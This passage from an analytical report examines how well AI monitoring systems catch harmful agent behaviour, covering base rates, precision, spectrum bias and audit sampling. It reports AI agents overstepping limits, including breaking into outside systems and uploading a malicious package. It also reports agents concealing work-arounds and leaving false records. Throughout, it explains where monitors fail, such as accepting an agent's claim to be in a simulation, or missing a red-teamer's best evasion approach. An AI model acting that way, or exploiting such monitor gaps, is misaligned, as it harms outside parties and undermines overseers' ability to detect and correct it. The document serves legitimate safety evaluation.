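| 847 fixed text patterns, rogue coding agents | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% (at 8.1%) | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting unethical acts | 86.1% | about 14% | 34.9% (at 8%) | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, faulty citations | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% (at 2%) | 0.9% |
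| Claude Opus 4.7, faulty citations | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% (at 2%) | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, faulty citations | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% (at 2%) | 0.1% |

Among the citation checkers, Gemini has the highest precision even though it misses more than half of the faulty citations. Its likelihood ratio is 9.5, against 5.9 for Claude and 1.3 for DeepSeek. A flag multiplies the odds that a citation is faulty by this ratio, so the three rank in the same order at every base rate. A test in which half the cases are harmful can therefore show which of two monitors will have the higher precision in use, provided their error rates stay the same, but judging whether that precision will be high enough also requires the base rate in use.

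### Why the base rate is uncertain

None of these base rates measures how often deployed agents do serious harm. Felicia and colleagues chose 8.1% when they assembled a test set of 7,935 transcripts, 639 of them rogue. They call this rate conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates from 23.9% to 82.2%, but the designers of those benchmarks picked tasks on which agents were likely to go wrong. Felicia and colleagues also say they generated their transcripts artificially partly because real rogue events in production are too rare for statistical evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one in twelve. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests and, according to a footnote, only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

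The 2% base rate for fabricated citations, which Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for conference submissions, may also be too high. The firm GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers (1.1%) at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. A paper usually cites dozens of works, so the share of citations that are fabricated should be much lower than 1.1%, unless GPTZero missed most of them or reviewers had already rejected the papers with the most fabrications. At a lower base rate, an audit's precision would be worse than the figures published for 2%.

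Base rates also depend on what counts as misbehaviour. *Wink* (2026), which used AI classifiers to sort coding agents' records, estimates the overall prevalence of misbehaviour at around 29%. The most common problems were failing to follow the user's instructions and failed calls to software tools. A company looking for sabotage would count almost none of these, so its base rate might be thousands of times lower.

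A new model can also change the rate. In *Wink*, Claude Opus 4.5 departed from instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops and failed at tool calls more often. The setting matters too. An agent that can only read files has fewer ways to do damage than one that can delete them, and an agent under attack from malicious users may misbehave more than the same agent doing routine work. Precision measured last month on one model may therefore not hold for this month's traffic, even if the monitor is unchanged.

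### Estimating the base rate from flags

A company that knows its monitor's error rates can try to work backwards from the share of cases flagged. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and supplied a correction:

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

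This is the previous section's formula for the number of flags, solved for the base rate. Subtracting on the top line removes the false alarms, and dividing corrects for missed cases. In the running example, the monitor flags 1.089% of transcripts, and (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives 0.1%, which is the correct base rate.

The correction works there only because the company knows the false-positive rate exactly. If it believed the rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, it would estimate minus 12 harmful transcripts, and if it believed the rate was 0.9%, it would estimate 212. False alarms make up so much of the flagged share that a tiny error in subtracting them greatly distorts the estimate. The same errors have little effect when harm is common. If 10% of transcripts were harmful, the estimates would be 9.9% and 10.1%.

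Measuring the false-positive rate more precisely helps, but it takes many more transcripts. To measure a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would have to run the monitor on about 38,000 transcripts already known to be harmless. Measuring it to within 0.01 points would take about 3.8 million, far more than the 100,000 the company set out to screen.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, examine rapid HIV test results from 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had estimated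 from only 32 uninfected people.

Evaluations of AI systems have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade other models' answers, and a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples.

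A negative estimate is useful because, unless it results from sampling error, it shows that at least one of the assumed error rates is wrong for the cases at hand. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when the flagged share is below the classifier's 3.2% false-positive rate. Zero is a possible value, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the problem is absent.

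The correction fails if the monitor flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, because its denominator is then zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, so no correction could recover the defect rate from the gate's results. An AI judge had been scoring the conversations for quality, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

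### Whether mostly false alarms make a system useless

A system whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. People often conclude otherwise from figures like these because they compare precision with 50% or 100% instead of with the base rate. In the version of the running example with 10 harmful transcripts, over 99% of flags are false, but reviewers who read all 1,009 flagged transcripts will see 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If they read 1,009 transcripts chosen at random, they should expect to find a harmful one only about a tenth of the time. The monitor reduces the reading by 99% and misses one harmful case.

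Whether such a monitor is worth using depends on what happens after it flags a transcript. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged transcript, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, or a little over nine hours per harmful transcript found. A company would gladly spend that time to discover an agent copying its model weights to an outside server, assuming its reviewers recognize the theft, but not to find agents that format code badly.

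By the same comparison, some monitors are close to useless. The fixed text patterns that Felicia and colleagues tested have a precision of 8.9% when 8.1% of transcripts are rogue, so a reviewer following those flags would do barely better than one picking transcripts at random.

The objection is strongest where a flag itself does harm. An employee who fails a polygraph may come under suspicion for years. The National Research Council pointed out that agencies using a sensitive threshold might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people to improve their chance of catching one threat. It advised that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

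Citation checkers raise a similar problem, since each flag amounts to an accusation that a named author invented a source. The ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference ran an automated checker on submissions and rejected papers without full review when it had confirmed the fabrication. Confirmation is essential because, at the precision Kim and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.7 with a 2% base rate, a conference that acted on flags alone would make about eight false accusations for every correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend treating a flag as a prompt for human review, not as a finding.

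A blocking monitor falls somewhere in between. A false alarm does little harm if it sends an agent to look for a safer command, but it can do a lot of harm if it suspends a customer's account. A level of precision that is acceptable in the first case may therefore be too low in the second.

### Adding a second test

Medicine can use imprecise screening tests largely because doctors can follow a positive result with a more accurate test, often one too expensive or invasive to give to everybody. According to the Council, the polygraph has no such follow-up test. AI companies can often build a follow-up test for their own systems.

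Suppose a second monitor reads the 1,089 flagged transcripts in the original running example. It detects 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It keeps 81 of the 90 correct flags and 50 of the 999 false alarms, so precision rises from 8.3% to 62%. Precision rises even though the second monitor is less accurate than the first, because the base rate among the transcripts it reads is 8.3% instead of 0.1%. However, the second monitor misses nine more harmful transcripts, which lowers the combined detection rate to 81%.

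This calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless transcript when the first has flagged it. If the second monitor wrongly flagged half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 would remain and precision would be only 14%. Anyone planning a two-stage system should therefore measure the second stage's false-positive rate on harmless cases that the first has flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

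The order in which cases pass between the stages also matters. Felicia and colleagues tested another combination, which accepted the text patterns' confident results, whether they flagged or cleared a step, and sent only uncertain steps to the language model. The language model therefore could not remove false alarms that the text patterns had raised with confidence. This combination flagged 44.4% of clean transcripts, against 5.6% for the language model alone, and its precision at the 8.1% base rate was about 13%.

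Kim and colleagues looked up each citation in three bibliographic databases and found that error rates depended heavily on how the results were combined. Flagging citations missing from any of the databases caught 83.5% of faulty citations but also flagged 72.9% of genuine ones, since each database has gaps. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced the false-positive rate to 4.9% and the detection rate to 25.1%. At a 2% base rate, the stricter rule raises precision from about 2% to 9%. Many of the faulty citations it misses refer to real papers but give the wrong details, so the titles appear in every database.

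Two AI monitors may make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data, follow similar instructions or receive the same incomplete transcript. *HALLMARK* offers some evidence of shared weaknesses. Most of the language models tested wrongly flagged many more genuine papers when the papers had appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on recent papers. Almost all the models also had the most trouble with swapped authors and slightly altered titles. If one such model flags a genuine paper because it is new, another may well make the same mistake. The reliability of a two-stage system depends on how often both models err on the same citation, which these results do not show.

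Adding a second monitor can reduce false alarms even when it is similar to the first. The second stage of Anthropic's auto mode is nearly identical to the first, yet it cleared all but about one in twenty of the first stage's false alarms. Anthropic measured the stages together, so that result already accounts for any errors they share.

A second check is more likely to make independent errors if it uses a different kind of evidence. Someone who is anxious during one polygraph test will probably be anxious during the next, so repeating the test would clear few of the loyal employees who failed. Nerves would not affect a check of their bank records. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine polygraphs with other screening methods, but found no serious investigation of whether this worked. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to check network logs, which record whether any data left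 the company's systems, after a monitor has reviewed the transcript.

Companies can test whether two monitors with false-positive rates of 1% and 5% make independent errors by running both on the same harmless transcripts. If the errors are independent, both monitors should flag the same 50 or so transcripts in 100,000. If the second monitor repeats every mistake of the first, both will flag the same 1,000.

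## Whether test cases before deployment resemble real ones

The precision figures above are all calculated from a detection rate. Before deploying a monitor, a company usually has few or no real harmful transcripts on which to measure that rate. Its developers therefore write transcripts in which an agent steals data or sabotages code, or have a model generate them, and count how many the monitor flags. The results on these synthetic test cases predict performance in use only if the cases resemble the harm that agents will do after deployment.

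### What a synthetic test estimates

Suppose developers build 200 harmful transcripts, 160 of them blatant and 40 subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and half the subtle ones, which makes 180 of 200, and the developers report a detection rate of 90%. If only a fifth of the harmful transcripts in real use are blatant, the same monitor will catch 60% of them. The overall rate is an average over kinds of harm, weighted by how common each kind is:

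detection rate = (share blatant × detection rate on blatant cases) + (share subtle × detection rate on subtle cases)

Developers choose what share of the test cases each kind of harm makes up, but nobody knows beforehand what the shares will be in use. Anyone who expects the 90% from the test to hold in use is assuming that the shares match and that the monitor does as well on real cases of each kind as on constructed ones. A kind of harm that no developer thought of is missing from the test, however common it turns out to be in use.

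A confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty. For 180 out of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 93%, but it accounts only for chance variation in which cases the developers wrote. With 20,000 transcripts of the same sort, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide, and the 60% in the example would still lie far outside it.

Constructed cases can also contain clues that real ones lack. A model told to play a saboteur may discuss its plan in its reasoning, and a monitor can score well by detecting that discussion. An agent that does damage through carelessness would have no plan to discuss. To check for such clues, developers can cut the harmful steps from a mixture of real and synthetic transcripts and ask reviewers which are which. If the reviewers can tell, the monitor may be able to as well.

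Harmless cases are easier to obtain, because a company that already runs agents can use its ordinary traffic. It should keep the confusing sessions, since removing them would make the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

### Spectrum bias in medicine and policing

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. It arises when the patients in a study cover a different range of severity from the patients who will later take the test. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people known to have the disease separately from people known to be free of it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be the most severely ill, which inflates the detection rate, and the controls tend to be the healthiest, which makes false positives look rarer than they are. Researchers can instead test everyone who arrives with a symptom such as a cough, then find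 out who has the disease.

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured the effect across 184 studies of diagnostic tests. Studies that compared patients with a separate healthy group overstated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 3.0 (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). This ratio is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. The detection rate is overstated by less, as the running example shows. The monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, so its diagnostic odds ratio is (90/10) / (1/99), or 891. If that figure were three times too high, the true ratio would be 297, and the monitor would catch 75% of harmful transcripts at the same false-positive rate.

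The size of the bias varies from test to test. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled several studies, some of which had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease. Excluding those studies did not materially change the results, but only five studies remained and the interval for the detection rate ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

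Police drug evaluations, in which trained officers judge whether someone has taken drugs, show the same effect. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* re-examines the research behind them. In a laboratory study by Bigelow, officers were less accurate with people who had taken a lower dose, and this held for every drug tested at more than one dose. The accuracy figures that Bigelow highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. Two field studies, by Compton and Adler, included only drivers whom police had already arrested for impaired driving.

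Researchers sometimes use the weaker design because the condition is too rare for a stronger one. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues had to recruit cases and controls separately when they evaluated hearing tests for children starting school, because prevalence was very low (*Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*). AI developers face the same problem. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, a company would have to correctly label 100,000 ordinary transcripts to obtain 100 harmful ones, and it may not have that many transcripts before deployment.

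### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors

According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic both run their offline monitors on synthetic transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. OpenAI also reports that, on real cases, its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this result if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The drug studies had the same weakness because they tested arrested drivers, whose impairment an officer could already see.

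Anthropic published more detailed results in April 2026, in *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview*. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only what the agent produces, including its reasoning. It flagged all three models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and 96% of a set of conversations selected for stealthiness. It flagged only 72% of another set, which consisted of single responses about high-stakes work from a model that Anthropic had prompted to adopt a misaligned persona. In some of the responses the monitor missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. It is debatable whether those should count as harmful cases, but Anthropic says that some of the signals were clear enough that it would want to catch them.

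Anthropic tested two versions of a second monitor, which reads the agent's instructions as well as its output. The earlier version gave its verdict immediately, while the later one reasoned first.

| Cases | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attempts at a hidden harmful task in the SHADE-Arena benchmark, with the agent's reasoning | 94% | 97% |
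| 69 successful attempts at a hidden task in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| Transcripts from an internal exercise in which people played the attacker | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

If serious misbehaviour is rare in Anthropic's traffic, the last row is close to a false-positive rate. That figure more than tripled between the two versions, so part of the improvement in the rows above may come from the later version flagging more in general.

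The seven transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk are the closest thing in the table to real harm. The later version caught five of them, one fewer than the earlier version, a difference that could easily be chance. Five out of seven is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. The seven are also not a random sample, because someone or something had to notice them before Anthropic could use them. Still, this fifth row shows that the later monitor does miss some cases, although it missed none in the first row.

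All these rates cover only the first flag, and a later filter can still discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. The rates are also specific to the monitor's version. In April the second monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.6. By August it ran on Opus 4.8, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the April percentages describe the earlier version.

### Whether hard tests give a safe upper bound

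One way to address spectrum bias is to make the test cases harder than any likely to occur in use, so that the measured miss rate should be an upper bound on the real one. For example, if a monitor misses 20% of skilled people's attempts to get harmful actions past it, it should miss at most 20% of a less skilful agent's attempts.

Developers of monitors have no scale for the difficulty of their test cases, whereas engineers testing a bridge know how much weight they have added and that more weight is always harder to bear. Developers know only that their own attempts to find harder cases stopped succeeding, and a more capable team or another month of work might have found cases that the monitor misses more often. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the measured miss rate of a single monitor ranged from under 1% to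 23% depending on how they produced the test cases. A developer who stopped at the bottom of such a range would publish a worst-case miss rate more than twenty times too low.

Hard tests can also produce an upper bound on a monitor's miss rate that is correct but too high to be useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic reports that about three-quarters of the medium-effort approaches largely failed against the later version of its second monitor, while the best approach went almost entirely undetected. If the best approach sets the upper bound, the monitor might miss nearly everything. Anthropic still considers the detection rate on individual transcripts high for most kinds of misalignment risk, because it thinks the model would be unlikely to find and exploit the weaknesses by itself. That may well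 be right, but the argument now depends on a judgement about the model's abilities rather than on the test.

The bound also fails when real cases are difficult in a way the testers did not consider. Most hard tests feature an agent that is hiding something, but a monitor can also miss an agent that hides nothing, even though that case seems easier.

### A check against real incidents

Anthropic was able to check its monitors against real events in September 2026, when it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is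 installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

Anthropic ran its offline monitoring pipeline on the transcript afterwards. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic concludes that the monitor had accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and so treated the activity as permitted. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal what it did.

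The monitor flagged the attack on real systems at a rate of 1%, and in April its previous version flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions and may count different units. If it holds, the flags carried almost no information, since a session of a thousand actions would produce about ten flags whether it was an attack or routine work. Anthropic judges that the pipeline would probably not have flagged the incident.

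Reading an agent's reasoning can still help a monitor catch harm. Anthropic also tested two of the other incidents. In the one involving Claude Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack. In the one involving an internal research model, it flagged the transcript only because the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had caused harm. Without that reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The 50% figure for Mythos 5 needs a false-positive rate beside it, since a monitor that sees less context may also flag more harmless actions.

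Auto mode, the classifier that reads transcripts without the agent's own prose, also performed unevenly across the three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's transcript looked unusually like a normal exercise, and that auto mode is instructed not to block activity that belongs to one. The two monitors each did badly on a different incident.

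The Mythos 5 incident is enough on its own to disprove the claim that this pipeline reliably catches reckless attacks on real systems, whatever its score on synthetic cases. The visibility of the reasoning was a cause of the failure. When Anthropic changed only that, the flag rate on the same actions rose about fiftyfold, which is better evidence about why the monitor failed than a lower benchmark score would have been.

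This incident is not enough to estimate a miss rate. The many actions in the transcript are parts of one event, so they count as one case, not hundreds. One miss in three incidents is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and even that range assumes the three are a fair sample. They came from one partner's exercises and shared a fault, and the search through past transcripts that uncovered them may have overlooked others. All three were also cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an agent that quietly falsified research results.

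Anthropic also reports that its newly built blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is weaker evidence than the results for the older monitors, because Anthropic built the new ones to detect this type of failure. An independent test would need incidents that the developers had not seen.

Real incidents help developers build better synthetic cases. Before these events, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built simulated versions. In 150 runs of one of them, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, which would give a monitor's developers about 120 harmful transcripts. These come from a model pursuing its task rather than playing a villain, so they should contain fewer of the clues that make constructed cases easy. However,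 in every harmful run the model expressed the belief that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right, so a monitor that classifies the behaviour as acceptable is not necessarily wrong.

### Testing at the threshold that will be used

Even with realistic test cases, the measured error rates won't match those in deployment if the developers test at one threshold and deploy at another. If the reviewers in the running example can read only 160 flags instead of 1,089, the company has to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, which lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%. Quoting the 90% would then overstate how much the deployed monitor detects.

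Developers should also choose the threshold before they see the results. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* found that researchers had often decided after a study which value counted as positive. A threshold chosen because it performs best on one set of cases partly fits chance features of that set, so it will usually perform worse on new cases. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold using one set and report the error rates from another.

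Strict thresholds need large tests. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 harmless transcripts will produce one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests will produce none. The table shows how precisely a test can estimate the rate when the number of false alarms equals the expected number.

| Harmless transcripts tested | False alarms | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
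|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

About 10,000 harmless transcripts are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a factor of two, and about 100,000 to measure it to within a fifth. Developers who only want to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1% can use 3,000, but the monitor must raise no false alarms. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass that test only 22% of the time.

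Every false alarm is a flag, so reviewers can run the monitor on ordinary traffic and read only the transcripts it flags. In the running example at the strict threshold, that means reading 160 of the 100,000 transcripts. The 40 harmful transcripts that the monitor misses would wrongly count as harmless, but among nearly 100,000 they make no practical difference to the false-positive rate. Repetition is a bigger concern. If most of the traffic comes from a few engineers doing similar work, the transcripts may contain much less variety than 100,000 unrelated ones would, and the intervals in the table will be too narrow.

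A developer with too few harmless transcripts to measure a very low false-positive rate directly can measure the monitor at looser thresholds and extrapolate. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% takes only about a tenth as many cases as measuring one of 0.1% with the same relative precision. One standard method of extrapolation assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless cases each follow a bell curve. The ROC curve then becomes a straight line when the true-positive and false-positive rates are converted into standard deviations, so two measured points determine the rest.

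In the running example, the monitor detects 97% of harmful transcripts at a false-positive rate of 5% and 90% at a rate of 1%. The line through those two points predicts a detection rate of about 73% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate in the example is 60%. A company that relied on the extrapolation would therefore expect to catch about 13 more of every 100 harmful transcripts than it would. Because these numbers are invented, they can't be used to estimate how large the error usually is, but they illustrate how a curve can pass through both measured points and still bend away from the line at lower false-positive rates.

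A small group of unusual harmless sessions could cause a worse error. Suppose one session in 500 belongs to a security engineer whose authorized work looks just like an attack and scores equally high. Those sessions alone keep the false-positive rate at or above 0.2% until the threshold rises above their scores, and the monitor will then miss most real attacks too. A developer testing at a false-positive rate of 5% could easily overlook these sessions, because they account for only one false alarm in 25.

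The extrapolated detection rate also depends on how blatant the test cases are. At a strict threshold, only the highest-scoring cases count as detected, and synthetic transcripts that are slightly too obvious will include too many of them. More traffic does not correct this. A company whose agents run 10,000 sessions a day could measure its false-positive rate after ten days instead of extrapolating it, but its detection rate would still come from the cases its developers wrote.

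## Estimating what a system in use has missed

Once a monitor is in use, a company no longer has to rely on constructed cases, but it usually checks only the transcripts the monitor flags. In the running example, reviewers find the 90 harmful transcripts among the 1,089 flagged ones, but they don't read the other 98,911, so they don't learn that 10 of those are also harmful.

A detection rate calculated from the checked transcripts alone would be 100%, because the monitor flagged every harmful transcript the company knows about. The true rate is 90%. If an employee happened to find one of the ten misses, the calculated rate would fall only to 90 out of 91, or 99%. Medical researchers call this kind of error verification bias. For example, doctors may order a biopsy for patients who test positive and send most of the others home, so any cancers the test missed in the patients sent home are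 not counted.

The same bias affects estimates of how common harm is. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had occasionally worked around its instructions and then been dishonest about it or tried to make it harder to notice. The company said its monitoring pipeline detected this in less than 0.0002% of the model's outputs. The pipeline may have missed some cases, so the true share could be higher.

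In a larger case, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its models, around 133 million exchanges from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorized testing, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them, ai.rud.is reports. The classifier's precision on this traffic was therefore about zero, either because there was no misuse to find or because the classifier missed it.

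Anthropic argues for the first explanation on the grounds that serious help with a weapon would take repeated sessions over weeks. A classifier with a 10% chance of flagging each of 50 such exchanges would flag at least one 99.5% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, since a classifier that misses one of a person's requests could miss the rest for the same reason.

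### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

To correct verification bias, reviewers also need to read some unflagged transcripts chosen at random. The share of these that are harmful, multiplied by 98,911, is an estimate of the number of misses, and then:

detection rate = confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + estimated misses)

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method does not require the company to know the monitor's error rates in advance. However, the analyst has to weight the sampled transcripts to account for those nobody read. If reviewers read every flagged transcript and 1% of the unflagged ones, each unflagged transcript they read should count as 100. Pooling the two groups without this weighting would make the false-positive rate appear to be 50% (999 of 1,988 harmless transcripts) instead of 1%.

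When harm is rare, the sample will often contain none. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and all are harmless. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n when a sample of n cases contains no harmful ones. A share of 0.1% across 98,911 unflagged transcripts would be 99 misses. If the system caught 90 harmful transcripts, its detection rate would then be 90 / (90 + 99), or 48%. At five minutes a transcript, the review would take 250 hours and show only that the detection rate is somewhere between 48% and 100%.

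| Unflagged transcripts read, none harmful | Upper limit on harmful share | Misses that could remain | Lowest plausible detection rate | Chance of this result if there are 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 989 | 8% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99 | 48% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 75% | 34% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 3% |

A sample large enough to show a high detection rate will therefore usually contain some harmful transcripts. Among 30,000 transcripts, reviewers would expect to find about three of the ten misses. That would put the estimated detection rate at 90%, with a 95% interval from roughly 76% to 97%. Reading the sample would take 2,500 hours.

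These calculations assume that reviewers recognize harm when they read it. If they overlook a fifth of the harmful transcripts in both the flagged and unflagged groups, the estimated detection rate stays about the same, because confirmed flags and estimated misses both fall by about a fifth. But reviewers probably overlook a larger share in the unflagged group, where nothing directs them to a suspicious step, and this would make the estimated detection rate too high. A company can reduce the problem by mixing the two groups and hiding the monitor's verdicts from reviewers.

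Reviewers also cannot find harm that the transcripts don't record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues cite an outside investigation that estimated about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed contained false records of what the agents had done.

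Anthropic has made some random checks of the models that monitor its training runs and score its evaluations. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, choosing a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They "did not observe many important false negatives", but Anthropic gives no counts. If, for example, they spent 40 hours at five minutes a transcript and chose a third at random, they would have read 160 random transcripts. Even if they found no misses among those, up to 1.9% of the unflagged transcripts could be harmful, at 95% confidence.

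### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses in the same time if they concentrate on unflagged transcripts with high scores. In the running example, lowering the threshold from its middle setting to its low one would flag another 4,003 transcripts, including 7 of the 10 misses. The other 3 are among the 94,908 transcripts below the low threshold. If reviewers read 2,000 transcripts from the higher-scoring group and 1,000 from the rest, they should expect to find three or four misses, compared with an average of 0.3 in a simple random sample of 3,000.

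The company then has to weight the results. Reviewers read about half of the higher-scoring group, so each miss they find there counts as two. They read one in 95 of the rest, so each miss there counts as 95. If they found four misses in the higher-scoring group and none in the rest, the company would estimate eight misses in total and a detection rate of 92%.

With these weights, the estimated number of misses is right on average even if the monitor's scores are useless, as long as every unflagged transcript had a known chance of selection. But the estimate's reliability in any one audit depends on the scores. If all 1,000 transcripts sampled from the lower-scoring group are harmless, the rule of three implies that the group could still contain up to 285 misses. The detection rate could then be as low as 24%, whereas the lower limit from a simple random sample of the same size is 48%.

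Sampling near the threshold therefore works well only if low-scoring transcripts contain few misses. This is likely if the monitor scores harm slightly too low, but not if it cannot recognize a certain kind of harm at all. Transcripts like the one from the Mythos 5 incident, in which the monitor accepted the agent's claim to be in a simulation, might score no higher than routine work, so reviewers would rarely sample them.

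### Residual risk

The harmful share among the cases that nobody reviews is called the residual risk. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive an identity that connects it to the detection rate. They study language models' answers to mathematics problems when reviewers can check only a fixed share of them, but the identity also holds for flagged transcripts:

residual risk = base rate × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − review share)

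The numerator is the missed harmful cases as a share of all cases, and the denominator is the unreviewed cases as a share of all cases. In the running example, reviewers read 1.089% of transcripts, so the residual risk is 0.1% × 10% / 98.911%, or about 0.01%. This matches the 10 misses among 98,911 unreviewed transcripts.

A low residual risk does not show that a monitor works. If the company chose its 1,089 transcripts at random, the residual risk would be about 0.1%, and it could truthfully say that 99.9% of unreviewed sessions were harmless. The residual risk is informative only when compared with the base rate, which the monitor in the example reduces tenfold. As Gulati and Wunder point out, once the base rate and the review share are fixed, the detection rate determines the residual risk and vice versa, so a company that reports both has not given two independent pieces of evidence.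 Residual risk also cannot be used to compare two monitors if one of them runs on traffic where harm is rarer.

Gulati and Wunder also prove that, at a given base rate, the area under the ROC curve depends only on the detection rate averaged over every review share from 0% to 100%. Two systems with similar areas can therefore differ at the small shares that companies are able to review. In one of their experiments, two ways of ranking answers had areas too close to tell apart, but when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, one ranking caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

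### Planted cases and overlapping detectors

Because random samples reveal so little when harm is rare, companies also look for evidence that takes less work to gather. One method is to plant known harmful transcripts in live traffic and count how many reach a reviewer. Anthropic took five transcripts from an exercise in which its staff played the attacker and inserted them into a day's traffic. The filtering that follows the monitor's flags surfaced four of them. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%, and planted cases, like other synthetic test cases, may differ from real harm. However, they pass through the system as it runs that day, so they can reveal a broken data feed or a filter that discards too much.

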